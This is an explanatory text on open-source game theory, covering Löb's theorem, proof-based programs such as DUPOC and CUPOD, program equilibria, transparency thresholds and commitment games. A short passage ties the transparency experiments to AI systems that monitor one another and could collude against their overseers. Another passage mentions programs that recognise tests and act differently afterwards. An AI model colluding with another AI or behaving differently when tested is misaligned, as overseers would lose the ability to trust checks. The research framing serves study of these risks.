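Both predictions are wrong. Critch and colleagues prove that if k is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. Each DUPOC therefore gets 2 and each CUPOD gets 1, even though CUPOD is the program that cooperates by default.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the DUPOC question at several presentations, with around five minutes for discussion in small groups. About 95% expected the search to run out and the programs to defect. In an earlier paper, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch reports that he was wrong at first, and that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked all either were wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. These polls were informal,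 but they suggest that even experts who have the complete code, which is only a few lines long, can't rely on intuition to predict what it does.

### Löb's theorem

The three arguments fail because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for "p has a proof" and ⊢ p for "the system proves p". Löb's theorem says:

If ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

In words, if the system can prove that p is true if provable, then it can prove p.

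This is surprising because it seems we should be able to prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for any statement p. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Even if the hypothesis is false, we would like to say that if it is provable, then it is true. But if the system could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false. A sound system can therefore prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it can already prove p.

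For DUPOC, let p be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, and ignore the limit on proof length for now. If p has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. The proof system can derive this from the code, so ⊢ □p → p. By Löb's theorem, the system proves p. DUPOC finds the proof, and both copies cooperate. For CUPOD, let p be the statement that it defects against its copy. The same argument shows that both copies defect.

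The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then p." In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p. Logicians have a standard technique for constructing such sentences. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. By what Ψ says, the system can then prove p. So □Ψ → □p.
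2. We are assuming that □p → p. Combining this with step 1 gives □Ψ → p.
3. But that is just what Ψ says, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 2 gives p.

The proof is finite because a single self-referential sentence replaces the endless series of proofs about proofs. The argument that both answers are consistent also fails, because mutual defection would require that no proof of cooperation exist, and one does. As Barasz and colleagues put it, DUPOC's "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two answers. DUPOC is programmed to cooperate if it finds a proof of cooperation, and it has no similar instruction for proofs of defection.

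### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

A real program can only search proofs up to some length, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for bounded proofs. Write □ₙ p for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

If ⊢ for all k > k₁, □₍f(k)₎ p[k] → p[k], then there is some k₂ such that ⊢ for all k > k₂, p[k].

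For DUPOC, f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of up to k characters, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds for every k. The theorem then implies that DUPOC cooperates with its copy whenever k is above some threshold k₂.

How fast f has to grow depends on how many characters it takes to write down the number k. The theorem gives one general proof that covers every limit above the threshold. To get a proof for a particular limit, we substitute that number into the general proof, which adds only about as many characters as the number has digits. A trillion, for example, has 40 digits in binary. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof, so the proof eventually fits within it. In typical proof systems, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

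The theorem doesn't cover values of k below the threshold. DUPOC certainly defects against its copy when k is 10, because ten characters aren't enough for any relevant proof. It starts to cooperate somewhere above that, but Critch and colleagues don't calculate where. A forecaster who knows all the code of a DUPOC with a limit of 5,000 characters may still not know whether it will cooperate with its copy.

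### Opponents that aren't copies

An older solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs is to cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to your own. This is easy to predict but fragile, since adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. DUPOC is less fragile. Critch proves that two differently written programs with different proof limits can still cooperate, as long as both limits are large enough. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer.

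DUPOC also cooperates with the ε-grounded Fair Bot, although one program looks for proofs and the other runs simulations. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the Fair Bot, because it either cooperates without simulating DUPOC or copies DUPOC's action. So if there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and the Fair Bot does too. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Oesterheld gives this argument for a DUPOC with no limit on proof length.

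The result doesn't require either program to prove that the other is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. When q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

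A CDT agent is a harder opponent for DUPOC. Critch imagines the two players running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so the CDT agent defects, as it does against its twin. DUPOC therefore can't find a proof that the CDT agent will cooperate, because that statement is false, so it defects too and each gets 1. Critch objects that the CDT agent is aiming for an impossible outcome, because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An LDT agent that understood this would cooperate if it could expect DUPOC to find a proof that it will cooperate.

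### Working out outcomes level by level

Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs, called modal agents, for which a forecaster can calculate the outcome mechanically instead of inventing a new argument from Löb's theorem for every pair. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements are provable, with no limit on the length of the proofs. These statements are about what its opponent does against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. DUPOC and CUPOD without their limits on proof length are modal agents, and so are CooperateBot and DefectBot. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't, because its action depends on how its opponent's code is written.

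An unlimited DUPOC isn't a real program, because no computer can always determine whether a statement has a proof of any length. But we can still calculate what it would do. Barasz and colleagues show that the definitions of two modal agents always determine a unique outcome, and that nothing else about their code matters. The method comes from Kripke semantics, a standard way to evaluate statements about provability:

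1. Imagine a series of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. At each level, count a statement as provable if it is true at all lower levels.
3. Work out each agent's action at level 0, then at level 1, and continue upwards.
4. The actions eventually stop changing, and those are the agents' real actions.

There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 every statement counts as provable, even a false one.

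DUPOC and its copy cooperate at every level. At level 0, it is provable that the copy cooperates, so DUPOC cooperates, and so does the copy. At level 1, the only lower level is 0, where both cooperated, so it is again provable that the copy cooperates. The same reasoning applies at each higher level. Two CUPODs defect at level 0, because it is provable that the other defects, and at every level above it.

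When DUPOC plays CUPOD, both CUPOD's cooperation and DUPOC's defection are provable at level 0, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. At level 1, neither is provable, because CUPOD defected and DUPOC cooperated at level 0. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates. The same happens at every later level, because level 0 is below all of them and still rules out both proofs. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

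| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CUPOD against CUPOD | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC against CUPOD | C, D | D, C | D, C |
| DUPOC against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |

Level 0 represents the possibility that the proof system is inconsistent and proves everything. We need it because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. PA can prove only what is true at every level. Adding the assumption that PA is consistent gives a stronger system, PA+1, which can also prove whatever is true from level 1 upwards.

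This explains why DUPOC defects against CUPOD even though CUPOD cooperates with it. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate. PA can't prove this, because it would have to prove that CUPOD's search finds nothing, and it can't rule out that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. CUPOD's search for a proof that DUPOC will defect fails for the same reason, although DUPOC does defect. A forecaster who trusts PA can predict both actions by adding the assumption that PA is consistent.

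Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, in the last row, to improve on DUPOC, which gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For a proof in PA+1, the forecaster checks all the lower levels except level 0. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC, and defects against CooperateBot. It needs PA+1 for the second search because DUPOC defects against DefectBot only from level 1 upwards, so PA can't prove that DUPOC will defect. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would no longer cooperate with its copy.

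Two members of the group wrote a program that does these calculations. Critch and colleagues say it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

### DUPOC against CUPOD with limited proofs

The level-by-level method doesn't settle what happens when DUPOC and CUPOD can only search for proofs of up to k characters. PA can't prove that an unlimited search will find nothing, but it can prove that a limited search fails, by checking that no string within the limit is the right proof. A proof by this check would be far longer than k characters, but there might be a shorter one. If DUPOC found a short proof that CUPOD's search fails, both would cooperate, and if CUPOD found a short proof that DUPOC's search fails, both would defect.

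Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for large k, as in the unlimited case, but they couldn't prove it. The apparent symmetry between the two programs suggests, but doesn't prove, that they do opposite things. The proof checker treats the letters C and D as two particular symbols, and swapping them in the programs doesn't swap them in the checker, so one of the two proofs might fit within the limit when the other doesn't.

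Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, get round this by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Their system, S, is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. If we take any proof in S and swap the two symbols throughout, the result is still a valid proof, and it has the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD. The argument is then short:

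1. Suppose there is a proof of up to k characters that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC. Swapping the symbols gives an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. The same works in reverse.
2. These are the proofs that DUPOC and CUPOD are looking for, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.
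4. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects, and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k and confirms the conjecture for S, but it doesn't show that the outcome is the same in every reasonable proof system. For example, in a system that always writes C as 0 and D as 1, swapping them might change the length of a proof or make it invalid.

### What the computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The result is about 159,000 lines long and assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. AI models wrote most of it, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because Lean checks each of them. Lean can't check whether the definitions mean what they are supposed to, so a reader has to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and ten further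 definitions, including those of a program, the length of a proof, and one program playing an action against another.

The Lean code covers the DUPOC–CUPOD result and a new proof that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for S and show that this is enough. Altogether they consider twelve programs, which makes 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its copy. They determine the outcome for 69 pairs. For the other nine, they prove only how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs exist.

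They also found a mistake in the earlier paper, where Critch and colleagues had described a program called DIMCID. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. If its limit is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program, but Critch and colleagues had asked readers what it does against CooperateBot, marked the question "easy", and given mutual cooperation as the answer. DIMCID defects because a conditional in logic is true whenever its first part is false, which also allows the spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads in a few more lines to a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. DIMCID would find this second proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that it defects, whatever its opponent does.

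### Large limits and open cases

If the proof system is sound, a program's search for a proof of something false fails whatever the limit k, so a forecaster can predict the failure without knowing k. A prediction that a search will succeed is correct only if k is large enough for the proof to fit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that suitable limits exist but, like Critch and colleagues, don't calculate them.

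| Prediction | Limits for which it holds |
|---|---|
| DUPOC never cooperates with a defector | Every k |
| DUPOC and DefectBot both defect | Every k |
| DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates | Every k, in the system S |
| DUPOC and CooperateBot both cooperate | Large k |
| Two DUPOCs cooperate | Large k |
| Two CUPODs defect | Large k |
| DIMCID defects against any given program | Large k |

The nine undecided pairs involve statements that are true only because some other search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate too if it can find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But that proof must show, in at most k characters, that a search of up to k characters finds nothing.

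Such a proof can't always fit within the length limit. A program could take Nesov's diagonal step by searching for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect, and cooperating if it finds one. As with Nesov's agent, the search finds nothing if the proof system is sound, so the program defects. But no proof of up to k characters can show that the search fails and the program defects, because the program would find that proof and cooperate.

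Whether the proof about CupodTrollBot fits depends on an unsolved problem in logic. For any number n, S can prove that no proof of up to n characters leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that this proof must have at least n^c characters, for some c above 0, but don't know whether about n characters are enough. If DUPOC could find the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot, then about n characters would be enough. So we can predict that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, but not whether DUPOC will. For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proofs don't fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

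A limit on proof length can change whether PrudentBot cooperates. Without a limit, it cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues construct a version with a limit, which has to prove within k characters that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For DUPOC with the same limit, this again means proving that a search of up to k characters fails. The unlimited PrudentBot gets round this problem by using a stronger proof system, but the limited one can't. If the proof fits within k characters, the limited PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its copy. If not, all of them defect. A forecaster who used the level-by-level method and ignored the limit would predict cooperation in both matches, and could be wrong about both.

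## Narrowing the outcomes when several agents predict one another

Two DUPOCs can predict each other because each has the other's code, but most players know much less about one another. Suppose two agents know only the payoffs of their game and each other's decision theory, and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes this hierarchy as the standard analysis, and mentions weaker versions for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible. An outside forecaster who knows the same facts can sometimes work out exactly what the players will do, but sometimes can't rule out any outcome.

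### What rationality rules out

*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) call a strategy rationalisable if a player could choose it when the players' rationality is common knowledge. A rational player here chooses a best reply, which is a strategy with the highest expected utility given some belief about what the others will do. The player holds that belief fixed while comparing its strategies, as a CDT agent does.

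To find the rationalisable strategies:

1. Remove every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players.
2. Each player knows that the others won't use the removed strategies. Remove every strategy that is a best reply only if they might.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes a game in which this procedure leaves only one outcome. Two players each name a whole number, say from 1 to 3. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 is worth exactly 1, and naming anything higher is worth at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once both know this, naming 2 is worth exactly 2 and naming 3 is worth at least 2.5, so they both name 3.

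With numbers up to 100, the same argument takes 99 rounds. Each round after the first needs another layer of knowledge about the other player's rationality. With ten layers, the argument rules out only the numbers from 1 to 11.

In other games the procedure removes nothing. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet but can't communicate, and each has to go to either the station or the park. They both prefer the station.

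| | Bob goes to the station | Bob goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the station | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to the park | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann thinks that Bob will go to the station with probability p, the station is worth 2p to her and the park is worth 1 − p. Her best reply is the station if p is above 1/3 and the park if p is below 1/3. The same is true for Bob, so all four outcomes remain possible, including the two in which they miss each other. Ann may go to the station because she expects Bob there, while Bob goes to the park because he expects Ann there. Bob can explain why Ann would go to the park by supposing that she expects him there. Neither has reasoned badly, though each is wrong about what the other expects.

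Bernheim argues that rationality alone cannot rule out a rationalisable strategy. Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* likewise describes rationalisability as the consequence of common knowledge of the game and the players' rationality "(and nothing more)". A forecaster who predicts that Ann and Bob will meet must therefore be using further information.

### What it takes to reach a Nash equilibrium

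The outcomes in which Ann and Bob miss each other are not Nash equilibria, because either would gain by going to the other place. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know to rule out such outcomes. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' choices that player's conjecture. In a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, and each knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture.

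Bob knows what Ann expects him to do and that she will choose a best reply to it, so he gives positive probability only to those replies. Ann's conjecture about Bob likewise includes only his best replies to what he expects of her. Each conjecture therefore consists of best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires. For example, if the two want to meet and Ann knows that Bob expects her at the park, she knows that he will go there, so she goes too.

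With three or more players, the conjectures have to be common knowledge. The players also need a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because of differences in their information. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that these conditions can't be weakened. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, doubt the common prior and some of the other assumptions, and say they are dissatisfied with this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium.

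The conjectures are a bigger difficulty for a forecaster than the common prior. To apply the theorem, the forecaster must already know what each player expects the other to do, which is much of what the forecaster wanted to derive. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium Ann and Bob will reach, since they could both expect the station or both expect the park.

Even knowing the equilibrium may not be enough to predict an action. Suppose that, in Death in Damascus, Death has no appointment book and is a player who gets 1 for finding the man and 0 otherwise. Survival is still worth 100 to the man, and going to Aleppo still costs him 10. In the only Nash equilibrium, the man goes to Aleppo with probability 0.5 and Death goes there with probability 0.45. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret each player's probabilities as the other player's beliefs about what he will do, without assuming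 that anyone chooses at random. So Death thinks the man is equally likely to be in either city, the man thinks there is a 45% chance that Death will be in Aleppo, and either of them could go to either city.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, theory by theory

Two CDT agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as neither thinks it can influence the other. Defecting is best for each agent whatever it expects the other to do, so neither needs to know anything about the other, and a forecaster doesn't need to know what they expect.

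An EDT agent's choice depends on how strongly it thinks the two choices go together. Let r be its probability that the other player will make the same choice as it does, and suppose r is the same for both choices. With the payoffs from before, the agent calculates:

Cooperate: 2 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 2r

Defect: 1 × r + 3 × (1 − r) = 3 − 2r

It cooperates when 2r > 3 − 2r, so r has to be above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding figure was only 0.5005. The difference comes from the stakes. Cooperating costs the agent 1 whatever the other player does, and the other's cooperation is worth 2 to it. Its own cooperation therefore has to raise the probability of the other's by more than 1/2:

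P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect) > 0.5

In Newcomb's problem, a difference of 0.001 was enough. A high rate of matching choices isn't enough by itself in that problem or this one. For example, an EDT agent defects if 90% of people will cooperate whatever it does.

A forecaster who knows that both players follow EDT still doesn't know what r is. If both think it is 0.9, they cooperate, and if both think it is 0.6, they defect. If one thinks it is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.6, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3. An EDT agent that has already worked out the other's choice will also defect, because its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the other's. Common knowledge can therefore prevent cooperation if it lets the agents work out each other's choices before making their own. Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency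 equilibria" generalise Nash equilibrium to players who, as Halpern and Pass explain, may expect something different from the other for each of their own actions.

According to an older argument, which Barasz and colleagues trace to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, rationality alone is enough for cooperation. Two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. So if one cooperates, the other will too, and both prefer this to mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

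The trouble is that two CDT agents also reach the same decision, which is to defect. The argument needs each player to treat the other's choice as varying with its own, and a CDT agent doesn't do this. An LDT agent does, but only if it thinks that the other player's choice depends on the same procedure. Suppose it gives this probability q, and otherwise thinks that the other will cooperate with some fixed probability c. Then:

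Cooperate: 2q + (1 − q) × 2c

Defect: 1q + (1 − q) × (1 + 2c)

The terms with c cancel, so the agent cooperates when q is above 0.5, regardless of how cooperative it thinks the other agent would otherwise be.

Two agents can both follow FDT and still have a low q, because they may disagree about which computations count as the same, or one may settle its policy much earlier than the other. A player's choice can also depend on an LDT agent's choice even if the player doesn't follow LDT. DUPOC, for example, doesn't compare expected utilities, but it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. An LDT agent may therefore cooperate with DUPOC and defect against another LDT agent, so a forecaster needs to know how the two procedures are related.

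An extreme case is the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. Two differently written CliqueBots defect against each other, even though the same English description of their rule would fit both. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of differently written CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

### Agreements between programs

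CliqueBot still shows what players could achieve by choosing programs instead of actions. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player instead submits any program with different code, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The same construction works for many other outcomes. The players' programs carry out an agreed action when they meet the agreed program, and minimize the opponent's payoff when they meet any other. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibria in 2004, and in 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied commitments that depend on one another. According to Halpern and Pass, both works show that programs can sustain every individually rational outcome. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could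 secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call such a result a folk theorem, as game theorists call similar results about repeated games.

The agreement can be unfair. Suppose both programs can read the same random number. With probability 3/4 they both cooperate, and with probability 1/4 the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player then expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, and the column player expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The column player would prefer a program that always defects when the row player does. But such a program would have different code, so the row player's program would always defect against it and the column player would get only 1.

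Transparency makes these agreements possible because it changes what happens when a player deviates. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player switches from cooperating to defecting, the other still cooperates, so the deviating player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. If the other player's program can detect the switch and defect in response, the payoff falls from 2 to 1. Even a CDT agent would submit CliqueBot if it were confident that the other player was doing the same, because its choice of program affects what the other program does.

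The ordinary game has one equilibrium, while the game between programs has infinitely many pairs of equilibrium payoffs, which makes the forecaster's job harder. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against one that always defects. The theorem shows which agreements would hold once the players had submitted the right programs, but not which agreement they will choose or whether they will choose the same one. For example, if each player submits a CliqueBot written to get its player the larger share, the two programs don't match and both players defect.

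Duclaux and colleagues point out that the "programs" could also be company bylaws or national constitutions, as long as each side can inspect the other's. Neural network weights are harder to use this way, because one network can't easily interpret another's millions of parameters. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models write each player's strategy as ordinary source code. The model revises one player's code to do as well as possible against the other's, using feedback from the game's payoffs and from tests of whether the code runs. They report that this method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid. Because the model only approximates what the other program will do, it can't provide the guarantees that DUPOC's proofs do.

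### When players see only part of one another

Players may get some information about each other without being able to read a whole program. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward g, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and there is a probability ε that the decision leaks. If a firm expects the other to cooperate unless it learns that it is about to be sued, suing gains g and costs an expected ε × p. The firm cooperates if

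ε × p > g

For example, if suing gains an agent 1 and being sued loses it 20, a 10% chance of a leak is enough. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, defecting is worth 3 − 2ε and cooperating is worth 2, so the chance of a leak has to be above 0.5. This is the same threshold as for the EDT and LDT agents, because the agent's cooperation again has to raise the probability of the other's cooperation by more than 0.5. But here the leak is an effect of the agent's decision, so a CDT agent will cooperate too.

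Rationality rules out fewer strategies when players may believe that others will react to their choices. Halpern and Pass show that common belief in rationality then removes only "minimax dominated" strategies, whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. They require each player to believe that the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies. Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its best payoff, 2, is higher than defection's worst payoff, 1. The game of naming numbers still has only one solution, because the argument for that solution already relied on comparing best and worst payoffs. If players believe that nobody would react to a switch, the surviving strategies are again the rationalisable ones.

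What a player reveals matters only if it shows how the player will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the pure-strategy outcomes are exactly those of the original game. For example, a company could test a program on a thousand inputs and learn nothing useful if the program can recognise the tests and behave differently afterwards.

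Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments to see how much transparency cooperation requires. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 3 and cooperating alone −1. The players chose from eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four that simulate their opponents. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which of the eight its opponent is, rather than the opponent's code. It works out which of the eight it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold that measures its caution.

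Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average, from none at t = 0 to all at t = 1. Duclaux and colleagues varied t in steps of 0.01 and blurred the opponent's identity in two ways. The behavioural version makes programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and the syntactic version does the same for programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

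| Caution α | Behavioural | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. In the behavioural version with α = 0.8, every equilibrium results in mutual defection at t = 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at t = 0.48. More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need to know exactly which opponent they face.

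These thresholds come from one game and eight very simple programs, and they depend on the assumption that certain proofs about failed searches don't fit within DUPOC's limit. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs do fit, cooperation was still possible at high transparency, but it was also possible in some ranges of low transparency and not in the ranges between. They don't claim that more transparency always allows more cooperation. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where mutual cooperation would mean colluding against the people who oversee the systems.

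### What can select an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, symmetry between the agents can give the forecaster a reason to expect one of them. Suppose meeting at the station is worth 2 to Ann and Bob, and meeting at the park is worth 1. If they are identical LDT agents and know it, each compares both going to the station with both going to the park, so they meet at the station. Identical CDT agents with the same beliefs will also meet, but the place depends on those beliefs. If each initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will go to the station, both go to the park.

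Symmetry is unhelpful when players need to do different things. Suppose two identical agents each get 1 if one goes left and the other goes right, and 0 otherwise. If they are deterministic and have the same information, they always fail. If each independently goes left with probability x, they succeed with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2. They could always succeed if they had a way to break the symmetry, such as a different number for each agent and a shared rule that matches numbers to directions.

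Players can also use features of the situation that aren't in the payoff table. If Ann and Bob like the station and the park equally but the station has a famous clock, both may go there because each expects the other to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. A previous meeting can have the same effect. The clock or the precedent works only if Ann and Bob each expect the other to be guided by it. A forecaster therefore has to know the players' culture and history, and what they know of each other's. An artificial agent might find a different option obvious.

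Evolution can select an equilibrium even if no agent predicts another. In the standard model, replicator dynamics, players meet at random and a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If a share x of the population goes to the station in Ann and Bob's game, going to the station earns 2x on average and going to the park earns 1 − x. The population ends up at the station if x starts above 1/3 and at the park if it starts below. If every starting share is equally likely, the population reaches the better equilibrium, the station, with probability 2/3.

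Duclaux and colleagues applied this model to their eight programs. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which the players both cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares, and all of them reached full cooperation, but with different mixes of programs. DUPOC survived in every population. In 955, it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a program that does to its opponent what the opponent would do to CooperateBot. These three cooperate with one another and so earn the same. A forecaster could have predicted that everyone would cooperate, but not how many would be DUPOCs.

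With partial transparency, every simulated population reached full cooperation when t was at or above the threshold in the table. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges in the behavioural version, where they cycled and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

The result for full transparency was slightly weaker under other assumptions. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that defect specifically against DUPOC or CUPOD, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unsettled proofs, 959 of the 1,000 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. DUPOC spreads slowly when it is rare in a population of defectors. If a share x of the population are DUPOCs and the rest are DefectBots, a DUPOC earns 2x and a DefectBot earns 0. DUPOC's share therefore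 always grows, but when it is only a millionth of the population, it grows by about 0.0002% per unit of time. To predict whether such a population will be cooperating on a given date, a forecaster would have to know how long it has been evolving.

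## Predicting responses to threats and rival commitments

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare to keep going. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's first.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Dare | 5, −5 | −20, −20 |

If a driver assigns probability d to the other driver daring, its expected payoff is −5d from swerving and 5(1 − d) − 20d = 5 − 25d from daring. So it dares if d is below 1/4 and swerves if d is above 1/4. A forecaster who knows only that both drivers follow CDT can't rule out any of the four outcomes, including the crash.

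Now suppose one driver throws its steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. The second driver is certain that the first will drive straight, so swerving gives it −5 and driving straight gives it −20. It swerves, whether it follows CDT or EDT. Both drivers are now easy to predict. This helps the first driver, which gets 5, and hurts the second, because anyone can foresee that it will choose its best reply.

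The economist Thomas Schelling stressed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options in this way. Economists call a player that commits first, and visibly, a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's work on markets in which one firm moves before its rival. To predict a leader's commitment, the forecaster works out the follower's best reply to each possible commitment, then picks the commitment that leaves the leader best off. In Chicken, a leader that commits to swerving gets −5, because the follower then dares, and a leader that commits to daring gets 5. The follower has to learn of the commitment before it chooses. A leader that knows the follower is blindfolded gains nothing by throwing away the wheel.

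### Paying a blackmailer

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who demands hush money from someone with a secret. If the victim refuses and exposes the blackmail, the secret comes out and both suffer. Suppose the blackmailer demands 10, and exposure would leave the victim worse off by 100 and the blackmailer worse off by 5.

Once the demand has arrived, a CDT victim compares −10 for paying with −100 for refusing, and pays. An EDT victim does the same, since it already knows it faces a demand. A blackmailer who foresees this will make the demand. Either victim would refuse if it expected paying to bring ten more demands of the same size, because it would then lose 110 by paying and only 100 by refusing.

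The prediction also depends on the victim's goals. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather harm both itself and the blackmailer than give in. With these payoffs, the victim would have to value revenge at more than 90, and a blackmailer who knew that the victim valued it that much would leave the victim alone.

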